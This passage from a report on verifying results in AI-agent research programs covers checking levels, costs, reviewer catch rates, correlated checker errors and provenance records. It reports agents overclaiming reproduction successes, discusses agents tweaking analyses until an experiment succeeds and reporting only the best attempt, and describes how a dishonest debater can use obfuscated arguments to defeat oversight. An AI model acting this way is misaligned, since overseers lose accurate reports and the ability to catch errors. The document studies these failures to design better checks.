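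Still, a 14% decline is small if the findings are wrong. Coupé and Reed contrast it with retraction, which reduced yearly citations by 65% in one study of biomedical papers and 69% in another. A program that finds an error should therefore withdraw the result, so that agents can't load it by default, instead of just recording a contradictory finding.

Heavy use of a result doesn't guarantee that anyone will replicate it. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found eligible replications for only 24 of 89 highly cited clinical studies.

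### When agents do the later work

Agents can build on a result within hours, so a fault that took Haber years to find might show up in a day. But the damage depends on how many results use M before one exposes the fault, not on how long that takes.

Suppose agents use M 24 times in succession, and each use has a 10% chance of exposing an error in it. An error would then affect about ten results on average, including M itself. If 20 hours are lost for each affected result and M has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is about ten hours. That is half the time needed to check M, so waiting is the better choice. If each use has only a 1% chance of exposing the error, the expected loss rises to about 22 hours, and an error has a 79% chance of going undetected through all 24 uses. If the agents start all 24 experiments at once, an error affects every one of them before the first agent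 can report a problem, and the expected loss is 25 hours.

Agents may also have a motive to make their results fit. If training rewards an agent for finishing an experiment that uses D, the agent gains nothing by reporting that D is faulty, and it can keep changing the analysis until the experiment succeeds. In the sharpest test above, the experiment succeeded only 5% of the time when D was faulty. An agent that makes 20 independent attempts and reports the first success will succeed 64% of the time with a faulty D, and almost always with a sound one. The ratio of the success rate with a sound D to the rate with a faulty one falls from 16 to about 1.6, so a reported success should raise confidence in D only from 90% to 93%. Other agents that don't know about the failed attempts will raise their confidence to 99.3%.

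Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that automated reviewers can make this worse. They tend to favour fluent, confident and positive claims, and in an automated program their verdicts also decide which hypotheses agents pursue next. Chauhan estimates that biases in finding, summarizing and judging evidence could together overweight positive results by a factor of 2.18. That figure is the product of three rough estimates (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), none measured in a working system, but all three biases favour positive results.

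The people who run a program can change these incentives more easily than a scientific community can. *MACC* (2026), a paper on research by groups of AI agents, argues that verification and correction are scarce where nobody rewards them. A program could give an agent as much credit for tracing a failure to a faulty dataset as for completing the experiment, and take failed attempts into account when it judges a success. The program would have to confirm reported faults, because agents could otherwise blame their inputs for their own mistakes.

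All of this assumes that discovering an error late does little harm. In exploratory work that is often true, because the worst outcome is some wasted computing. Lewandowsky and Oberauer themselves warn against giving undue credence to unreplicated results in clinical trials, where an error would harm patients. If a company uses M to decide whether to release an AI system, a fault in M could go unnoticed until the release itself exposes it, and some researchers argue that alignment offers no safe way to get such feedback. The company should therefore check M before the decision, even if its agents have used M unchecked until then.

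## What each level of checking costs in machine learning research

The cost of checking largely determines whether a program can check every result or has to choose which ones to check. In machine learning, checking a result can mean anything from reading the code to repeating the research from scratch. Recent cost estimates range from less than two dollars per paper to more than two million.

### Six levels of checking

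From least to most thorough, a checker can:

- inspect the artifacts, which means reading the write-up, code, data and logs, and perhaps running a few small tests
- rerun the same code on the same data with the same random seed
- rerun the code with new seeds
- change the data or the settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model)
- reimplement the method from its written description, without the original code
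- replicate the finding independently, with a separate team, its own code and data, and often its own way of measuring the outcome

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises a model's score on honesty metric M by 12 points. In this invented example, each check finds a fault that the cheaper checks missed:

| Check | Fault found | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting | The write-up mentions five languages, but all the test conversations are in English | 12 points, in English only |
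| Rerunning | The reported score came from an old results file | 10 points |
| New seeds | The original seed was lucky | 7 points on average |
| Changed settings | The baseline had a badly chosen learning rate | 5 points |
| Reimplementing | The code for M counted blank answers as honest | 3 points |
| Independent replication | M rewards cautious wording, whether or not the model is honest | None |

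Rerunning the code can confirm that it produces the reported number, which reading it can't, but a rerun repeats every bug. New seeds show how much of the gain was luck, and changed settings show how much the gain depends on the original ones, but both checks still use the original code. A programmer who rewrites the code from the description alone probably won't repeat a mistake such as mishandling blank answers, so the two versions will give different results. But that programmer will copy the definition of the metric, and so can't discover that it measures the wrong thing.

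Independent replication could expose any of these faults, but a team that found no gain wouldn't know which fault was responsible, or whether it had made a mistake itself. The checks that take less work are still useful because they narrow down the cause.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Researchers use overlapping terms for these checks. Under the definitions the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has used since 2020, a result is repeatable if the same team can get it again with the same setup, as when an agent reruns its own code. It is reproducible if a different team can get it with the original team's materials, for example by rerunning their code, and replicable if a different team can get it with materials it developed itself. Reimplementing a method on the original dataset falls between reproduction and replication. Older papers can be confusing because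 the ACM swapped the meanings of "reproducible" and "replicable" in 2020.

Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist who studies how AI researchers document their work, uses "reproducibility" for the whole range of checks, as long as independent researchers do them. Gundersen sorts attempts by what the original researchers shared (a description alone, or a description with code, data or both) and by how much has to match. The strictest standard requires the same output, a looser one requires the same analysis to support the same interpretation, and the loosest requires only the same conclusion. In the example, a rerun that gives 10 points instead of 12 fails the strictest standard but meets the loosest, because the method still seems to help.

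The share of papers that reproduce can depend heavily on the standard used. In the SCORE project, 865 researchers tested social science papers. Of the 143 papers that they could test, 74% reproduced at least approximately but only 54% precisely, according to BITSS's *Research-grade AI*.

Neither scheme has a term for reading code without running it. The ACM's definitions also depend on what counts as a different team, which is unclear when two agents use the same model.

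### From checklists to automated inspection

In 2019 Edward Raff published the results of trying to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162 (64%), according to *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist on which authors state what code, data and experimental details they have provided. Volunteers have tested published papers since 2018 through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), which is an official NeurIPS track this year. It accepted 16 papers, compared with the thousands that NeurIPS publishes.

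Iversen, Nasri and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that conferences rarely verify the checklists. They had an AI agent inspect 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers. The agent could retrieve code for 87, but only 8% of the papers had code that it could find for every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and mismatches between the paper and the code. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial.

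Inspection by agents is also getting cheaper. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that, for policy research, the lowest price of an automated reader that detects half of all errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year. A program can probably afford to have an agent inspect every result.

### Rerunning code that already works

The best agents can now rerun well-prepared code almost every time. CORE-Bench, a test from 2024, measures this by giving an agent the code and data from a published paper. At the hardest level, the agent has to work out what software the code needs, install it, run the code and answer questions about the output. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 35.6% of the 45 hard tasks for $73, or about $1.60 per paper. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer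 agents on a corrected set of 39 tasks. One completed all 39, and several others missed only one.

Part of the correction was to remove shortcuts. In 20 of the original 45 tasks, an agent could find the answer in a file that came with the code, without rerunning anything. A program should therefore delete old results from a package before asking an agent to rerun the code.

Agents also save human time. Nadgir and colleagues had five people attempt 20 papers, with or without an agent, for up to three hours per attempt. Unassisted attempts took about 2.1 times as long, and five of those 25 attempts ran out of time. The agent needed no human help in 19 of the 25 attempts that used it.

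But CORE-Bench includes only packages that someone had already confirmed to work, so it can't show whether agents recognize a result that doesn't hold up. REPRO-Bench comes closer because it deliberately includes social science papers with weak results and asks an agent to rate, from 1 to 4, how well the main findings reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes performance on this kind of task as still low.

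In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used an automated workflow to rerun the replication packages of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them. A discrepancy doesn't necessarily overturn a finding, so someone still has to decide which ones matter. In 496 articles, the workflow also found a way to do a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy, so later checks would take less computing time.

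### Rerunning machine learning papers as published

Agents do much worse when nobody has prepared the code for them. For each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment that would support the main claim and decided in advance how closely an agent's result had to match the paper's. Four agents each tried every paper. Because agents' own reports are unreliable, a separate model graded the attempts from their logs and outputs. The agents claimed 128 successes in 400 attempts, and the grader confirmed 73.

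| What the original researchers released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

Each attempt cost $12.21 on average, of which 78% was for GPUs. Including the cost of failed attempts, each confirmed success cost $66. None of the four agents used a Claude, GPT or Gemini model, so the best current agents might do considerably better.

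Checking one small experiment per paper is cheaper than rerunning the whole paper. SAI, a company that reviews research, tried to check every claim in the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. 机器之心's news report *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) gives SAI's estimates of the cost of fully rerunning 105 of these papers at public cloud prices. The median estimate was about $8,900 per paper. Seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million.

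*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that SAI's agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of the 92 papers with at least five claims to check, and more than 80% in only eight. Many of the failures were due to missing files, broken software or experiments too large for SAI's hardware, so they are weak evidence that the claims are false. Excluding experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed too much hardware, the median share of claims reproduced was still only 42% to 50%.

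### Reimplementing from the description

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can reimplement 20 papers from ICML 2024 without the authors' code. A model marks each attempt against a detailed list of requirements that the papers' authors helped to write. The best agent at launch scored about 21%, but that result is too old to show how well current agents perform.

A newer test, *PaperBenchX* (2026), covers 12 areas of science and engineering. An agent has to rebuild a paper's key experiment in the simulation software that specialists use, and the graders rerun its work from a clean start before scoring it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, according to 黄 (2026) in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*. But GPT-6 Astra scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 of the 93 tasks. On 70 of the tasks, none of the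 ten agents achieved a full reproduction.

One of Astra's failures shows how a reimplementation can introduce its own errors. The task was to simulate eight small antennas inside a phone. Astra worked for almost three hours, and both of its simulations ran properly. But it wrote one key dimension into a settings file and never applied it to the simulated structure. A research program could have mistaken the resulting mismatch for evidence against the original paper.

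Giving agents more computing doesn't seem to help much. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) limits PaperBench attempts to 10 hours because earlier agents' scores mostly levelled off within the first hours of a 36-hour run. Failed attempts in Salunkhe and colleagues' study used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper.

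Reimplementing a statistical analysis may be easier than reimplementing a training method. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that when the strongest models reimplemented analyses from social science papers without the original code, more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors they produced exactly matched the originals. Better records also help. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), giving agents a structured record of the research raised their success rate on hard reproduction tasks from 46.0% to 54.5%.

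Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Experts spent more than 1,000 hours preparing the PaperBenchX tasks, or about ten hours each.

### The cost of a failed attempt

A successful reproduction is much more informative than a failed one. Suppose 90% of results are right, and an agent reproduces 40% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Success raises confidence in a result from 90% to 99.4%, while failure lowers it only to about 85%. If a program held back every result its agents failed to reproduce, it would hold back 64 out of every 100, and 54 of those would be correct.

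Investigating a failed reproduction could take longer than the attempt itself. In 76 of their 400 runs, Salunkhe and colleagues found that the agent had followed the paper's method faithfully but got a result outside the permitted range. They couldn't separate the agent's errors from the effects of different seeds and hardware, because nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines.

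Attempts to reproduce the same paper can also produce conflicting results. In a public event in the summer of 2026, 1,221 participants used coding agents to test 2,226 ICML papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and that 266 papers reproduced fully. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the refutations participants announced were wrong.

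The event's organizers offered $20 of computing to each of the first 750 participants to request it, or at most $15,000 in total, according to ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. Participants may have spent more of their own money. They found some real faults, including a program that optimized a different quantity from the one in its paper's theory. They also found a counterexample that appeared only in longer experiments than the cheapest tests would have run.

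### The cost of a check compared with the original work

A research team usually tries many things before it gets the result it reports. Suppose agents developed the honesty-training method in 40 training runs of 10 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU). The reported gain comes from two of these runs, one with the new method and one with the baseline. Repeating those two takes only 5% of the original computing:

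| Check | Training runs | GPU-hours | Share of original computing | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting | 0 | 0 | 0% | Reading |
| Rerunning | 2 | 20 | 5% | Installing software |
| Ten new seeds | 20 | 200 | 50% | Very little |
| Five changed settings | 10 | 100 | 25% | Choosing the settings |
| Reimplementing, with six trial runs | 8 | 80 | 20% | Writing new code |
| Independent replication, with six trial runs and three seeds | 12 | 120 | 30% | New code, data and metric |

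In this example, rerunning with new seeds takes the most computing, although it can reveal only one kind of fault. Independent replication takes less computing but much more work of other kinds, especially if people have to label the new data. Which is easier depends on whether the program is shorter on GPUs or people.

### Training runs too large to repeat

When one training run accounts for most of the original work, as with a company's largest model, repeating it would take about as much computing as the company used. Even then, the new model would probably differ from the original, because small rounding differences between chips can grow over a long run. Sometimes the materials are no longer available. Four of the ICML papers that SAI reviewed depended on models that their providers had withdrawn.

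A checker can avoid retraining by starting from the finished model. This is enough to find mistakes in how the researchers tested it, and occasionally in how they described its training. One of the ICML papers described a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the released model, 6.31% had been trained, as 机器之心 reports.

But a check that starts late in the process misses any error made earlier. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), 67 teams tested 64 psychology articles and could fully reproduce 58.2% when they began with the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they began with the raw data. Most of the difficulty was in cleaning the data, excluding participants and constructing variables, which a checker who starts with the final dataset never sees.

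A checker can also repeat the experiment with a smaller model. Failure would cast serious doubt on the claim, but success wouldn't show whether the method works at full size.

A third option is to replay parts of the run from saved copies of the model, as with the training certificates described earlier. If the company used the wrong learning rate throughout, replaying just one of 1,000 intervals can reveal it, which takes about 0.1% of the original computing. The checker has to take the learning rate from the written method, because replaying with the company's settings would repeat the mistake. If the fault affects only 10 of the 1,000 intervals, the checker has to replay about 26% of the run for a 95% chance of finding it.

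Replaying short intervals of a training run leaves less time for rounding differences to grow, so the checker can require a closer match. But only another full run with a different seed could show whether that seed would have produced a more or less honest model.

### Which policy suits each level

Inspection takes so little work that a program can inspect every result before using it. For levels of checking that take more work, the choice of which results to check depends mainly on how many results an error would affect.

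Suppose 10 of 100 results are wrong, each result took 400 GPU-hours to produce, and the checks take as much compute as the table above lists. Inspecting all 100 finds two errors. Rerunning the other 98 takes 1,960 GPU-hours and finds two more, at 980 GPU-hours per error. Independently replicating the remaining 96 takes 11,520 GPU-hours and finds five of the last six errors, at about 2,300 GPU-hours each. If every affected result takes another 400 GPU-hours to redo, a rerun is worthwhile when an error would affect at least three results, and a replication when it would affect at least six. Both checks are therefore worthwhile for metric M (25 affected results) and dataset D (seven), but neither is for ablation X (one).

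The catch rates here are invented, and the calculation leaves out false alarms; including them would raise both thresholds. But it suggests ranking results by how much they are reused when choosing which to rerun, as well as which to replicate, unless the runs are very short. If a program's reruns take a few minutes, as many of the CORE-Bench tasks do, it can rerun everything.

Independent replication is too expensive to use on every result, so it suits random audits. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assumed, replicating 50 randomly chosen results would cost $12,000 in computing and give a rough estimate of how many errors inspection and reruns had missed. A depth cap also works best with independent replication, which can test a whole chain at once.

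Using a result in later experiments can often remove the need for separate checks that use new seeds or changed settings. An agent that applies the honesty-training method to another model has to use a new seed and usually new data, so the program gets both kinds of evidence from that experiment.

Labels are useful at every level if they record which checks a result has passed. For a training run too large to repeat, the label might list the intervals that a checker replayed.

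## How often checkers miss errors, and whether they miss the same ones

A check's value to a program depends on the share of errors it catches. If one check misses too many, the program can add a second, but the second helps only if it catches errors the first missed.

Suppose two checkers each catch 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors (40% of 40%) get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 40% get past both, so the second checker adds nothing.

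Real checkers are usually somewhere in between. Let m₁ and m₂ be the fractions of errors that the two checkers miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. The fraction that both miss is then:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a formula for how often two AI models accept the same false claim. If two checkers each catch 60% of errors, the formula puts the share that both miss at 16% + 24% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0.5, 28% of errors would get past both checkers.

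Metric M has a 5% chance of being wrong. Of 1,000 metrics like it, 50 would be wrong, and a check with a 60% catch rate and no false alarms would pass 20 of those along with the 950 correct ones. A pass therefore lowers the chance that M is wrong from 5% to 2.1%. For more doubtful results, a pass leaves much more risk:

| Chance of error before any check | After one pass | After two passes, independent misses | After two passes, identical misses |
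|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| 50% | 29% | 14% | 29% |

A 60% catch rate is also too low to make checking M worthwhile at 20 hours of repair per affected result, since the break-even rate is 80%.

### Catch rates for reviewers who read

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test of whether AI reviewers can find errors in published papers. It contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough for a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, catching 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error.

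That 6.1% may be too low, because Son and colleagues counted every other reported problem as a false alarm. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which also uses papers that their authors later corrected, notes that a checker may find real errors that the authors never listed. The number of false alarms measured this way is therefore an upper limit.

AI reviewers had improved considerably by 2026. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55.2% of the errors. Google's tool, which uses the same model but divides each paper into segments and uses more computing power on the difficult ones, caught 89.7%.

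These numbers overstate the improvement since o3. Equations were already o3's strength, and it caught 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors when given four attempts at each paper. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader. The corrections may also have been in newer models' training data, since SPOT's papers date from 2024 onwards. Jayaram and colleagues don't report false alarms on SPOT, but when they offered the tool to conference authors, only 56% at one conference and 65% at another said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

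Other researchers planted errors in recent papers, which avoids the problem of training data. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI reviewers on astrophysics and machine learning papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, including econometrics and genomics.

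| Planted errors | Caught by the best reviewer | That reviewer's false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 177 in astrophysics (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 70.6% | 2.8% of its comments on clean papers |
| 180 in machine learning (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 81.1% | 13.0% of its comments on clean papers |
| 100 in psychology (Litvak) | 71% | Not measured |
| Errors in eight fields (Nguyen and colleagues) | 71.6% | Not measured |

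The 13.0% amounts to nine false alarms in 15 machine learning papers, few enough for a program to look into easily. Comments about mathematics were much less reliable. Of the mathematical comments that the stronger reviewers made on the clean machine learning papers, 67% were false. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

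A program can't assume that a checker will catch about 70% of errors, because the rate depends on the difficulty of the errors, the model and its instructions. The models caught nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so he made the errors harder, and the 71% partly reflects the difficulty he chose. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models a one-sentence instruction to review the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's.

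Reviewers also miss some kinds of error more often than others. In the astrophysics papers, the best reviewer caught 80% of numerical errors but only 47% of false statements about cited work. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked whether the authors had left any out. An agent that reports only its best result makes the same kind of omission.

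### Human reviewers

Human reviewers who read a paper without help may catch even fewer errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major planted errors, and reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 per paper, or about 30%. Short training courses made little difference. The AI results come from different papers with different errors, so they don't show that AI reviewers are twice as good.

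People find more errors when they can query a record of the research. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a paper written by an AI agent. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four, who could also question an AI auditor with access to the agent's full research record, found an average of 3.5.

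The record made a similar difference when an AI auditor worked alone. The auditor had to find 25 altered claims among 50, and its score combined the share of altered claims it caught with the share of the claims it flagged that were in fact altered. It scored 0.965 out of 1 with the record, but 0.268 with only the report. Every altered claim contradicted something in the record, so this test measures how well the auditor compares a report with the record. It doesn't show whether the auditor would notice that the original research was wrong.

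### Do models miss the same errors?

Running the same model again may add little. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors, but Son and colleagues found that o3 caught 18.4% of SPOT's errors in one attempt and 37.8% in four. These results may differ because o3's findings varied by chance from run to run, while newer models consistently find the errors they are able to find. Repetition also produces more false alarms. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model reports ten problems per run, and each run has a 10% chance of including a critical error. Someone would have to sort through about 100 reported problems to find one critical error.

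Different models find different errors, but they overlap much more than independent checkers would. Pooling every system in Litvak's test raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models together caught 83.3% of errors, against 71.6% for the best one. If the six had missed errors independently, they would have left only about 0.7% uncaught, but they left 16.7%. Adding the other five models to the best one helped about as much as adding one independent checker that catches 41% of errors.

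Some of that 16.7% may not be a shared blind spot, because reviewers may have been right to ignore some of the planted errors. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged that two were not errors and five were ambiguous.

There is other evidence of overlap:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In one extreme case, models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.
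- Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Two AI reviewers' criticisms matched in 21% of pairs, against 3% for two human reviewers.
- Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models gave only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Kim and colleagues' comparison exaggerates the difference between AI and human reviewers because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, while human reviews averaged almost nine. If two reviewers share two criticisms, 8% of the possible pairings of one reviewer's criticisms with the other's are matches when each makes five (2 of 25), but only 2.5% are when each makes nine (2 of 81).

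Using models from different developers helped only a little in one test. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on short true-or-false claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' activity, that share rose slightly. Each model's error rate matters as much as the correlation, so a program shouldn't replace an accurate checker with a much weaker one just because it is different.

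A program can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and this method misses the error.

### What tools and executed tests add

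Checkers that work in different ways may share fewer misses. In the astrophysics test, Zubeldia and colleagues compared their own system, Skepthical, with Claude Code. Skepthical has to retrieve and read cited papers, while Claude Code wrote and ran small programs to check calculations. Skepthical missed 29% of the errors and Claude Code missed 39%, and the correlation between their misses was 0.27. By the formula above, about 17% of the errors would get past both systems. For citation and numerical errors, the correlation was close to zero.

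Claude Code could have retrieved cited papers too, but never did. When given only a one-sentence request for a review, it didn't write any programs either. So a research program that needs tests run has to require its checkers to run them. Tools helped less in machine learning, where Claude Code's catch rate was 73%, compared with 72% for the same model without tools.

Sun and colleagues compared two ways for the same model to judge attempts at a task: reading transcripts and running checks. Each of 36 command-line tasks had five attempts, some successful and some not. The model picked a successful attempt for 24 tasks when it read the transcripts, and for 30 when it ran checks on the files each attempt had left behind. A tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had worked, which may have favoured the executed checks because they sorted attempts into only a few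 grades.

### Letting an opponent choose what to check

A checker who doesn't know where an error is may spend all their time on the wrong part of a result. One solution is to let an opponent who has a reason to expose errors choose what the checker examines.

In refereed delegation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described in 2011, two agents run the same program, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. Suppose the program has 1,024 steps, and the agents start from the same data but report different answers. The referee asks each agent for a hash of its data after step 512. If the hashes match, the agents must have diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first half. The referee keeps halving the range this way, and after ten exchanges has found a single step where the agents agree on the input but not on the output. The referee runs that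 step to see who is wrong. A program of a million steps would need only about 20 exchanges.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to machine learning programs. The referee finds the first training step on which the agents disagree, then the first operation in that step where their results differ, such as a matrix product, and reruns only that operation. Two honest agents with different chips could disagree because of rounding, so Verde also includes versions of common operations that always do the arithmetic in the same order.

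The referee reaches the right answer if at least one agent is honest, but it can only tell whether an agent ran the program correctly. If the code for M counts blank answers as honest, two honest agents will get the same wrong score and have nothing to dispute.

Debate extends the idea to claims that nobody can settle by running a program. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In one version, an AI system defends a claim by dividing it into smaller claims, and an opponent picks the one it thinks is false. The defender then divides that claim, and the two repeat the process until the disputed point is small enough for a human judge to examine. If each claim has four parts and there are five rounds, the argument could contain 1,024 final points, but the judge examines only one. For M, that point might be a single conversation that the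 opponent thinks M scores wrongly.

Debate relies on the opponent to find the flaw in a false argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and supports this by dividing the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claiming that none of them contains a divisor. A test like Miller's can show the opponent that the number isn't prime, but not what its divisors are. If only one range contains a divisor, the opponent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. The judge can't accept the opponent's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, correct argument.

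Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their method, the prover's opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to pick out a false one. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. These estimates are consistent with the number not being prime, and a prover who doesn't know where the divisor is can't improve on them.

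Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing than its opponent if it has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates change slightly. The argument about divisors isn't stable, because the number is prime if every range has a 100% chance of containing no divisor, but may well not be if every range has a 99.9% chance. Nobody knows how many important true claims have a stable argument. Debate also can't expose an error that both debaters overlook, which is a particular risk if they are copies of the same model.

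### How this changes the choice of policy

Low catch rates strengthen the case for requiring certificates, because a sound proof checker doesn't depend on how well reviewers read proofs.

Checking everything by reading is still worthwhile because it is cheap. The best reviewer in Litvak's test cost about $0.30 per paper, not counting the time people spend on false alarms.

Missed errors undermine depth caps more, because a depth cap resets the unverified depth to zero after each passed check. Suppose each result in a chain of 100 has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and the program checks the results in groups of ten, using a check that catches 60% of faulty groups. Even if all ten groups pass, there is a 34% chance that the chain contains an error. A program should carry that remaining risk forward after each check.

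A low catch rate doesn't change the order of checks ranked by reuse if the rate is the same for every result. But faults in a metric are probably harder to spot than faults in a dataset. If reviewers catch 30% of faults in metrics and 80% in datasets, an hour spent checking dataset D averts about six times as much expected loss as an hour spent checking metric M. If checks were perfect, it would avert about twice as much.

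If the program knows its auditors' catch rate, it can correct the results of a random audit for missed errors. If auditors with a 60% catch rate find six errors in 300 results, the best estimate is ten errors, or 3.3%. This doesn't correct for blind spots that all the auditors share. Labels should therefore record which model made each check, so that nobody counts three readings by the same model as three independent checks.

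The order of the checks also matters for M. If M has already passed a quick reading with a 60% catch rate, it still has a 2.1% chance of being wrong, which is an expected loss of about ten hours. Even a 20-hour check that caught every error would then take more time than it saved, unless an error in M would cause harm beyond the rework.

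## What must be checked again after an upstream change

A check is valid only for the inputs it used. If someone checks metric M and an agent then edits M's code, the check applies only to the old version of M. Checks on the 24 results downstream of M are in doubt too, because those results used the old version. The work required by any policy therefore includes repeating checks.

Repeating checks can take longer than doing them the first time. M takes 20 hours to check. If agents edit M once a month and fully recheck it after each edit, M alone takes 240 hours a year. If each of the 24 downstream results takes four hours to recheck, every edit adds another 96 hours. A program can avoid much of this work by repeating only the checks that an edit has undermined, but it needs a record of what each result depends on to identify them.

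### What a provenance record contains

W3C PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. Entities are objects such as datasets and models, activities use or produce them, and agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. For example, a research agent might carry out a training run that uses dataset D and produces a model. Anyone who later doubts the model can follow the recorded links back to D.

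Most research teams rely on simpler tools. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du et al., 2026) reviews what these tools store. Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases store each run's settings, metrics and output files, and sometimes which model came from which. Data-versioning tools such as DVC store the history of files and identify each version by its hash. A team can add notes about which evidence supports which claim, but every team does this differently. Such notes matter because an agent can copy a sentence from an earlier draft even though the data cited in that sentence doesn't support it, and a record that shows only where the sentence came from won't reveal the problem.

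A minimal record for metric M, along the lines that Yin and colleagues propose, might look like this:

| Field | Entry for metric M |
|---|---|
| Identity | Version 3, with a hash of the code |
| Definition | What counts as misleading a user, version 2 |
| Inputs | Hashes of 500 human-labelled conversations, the judge model and its instructions |
| Origin | The agent, its model version, the run and the date |
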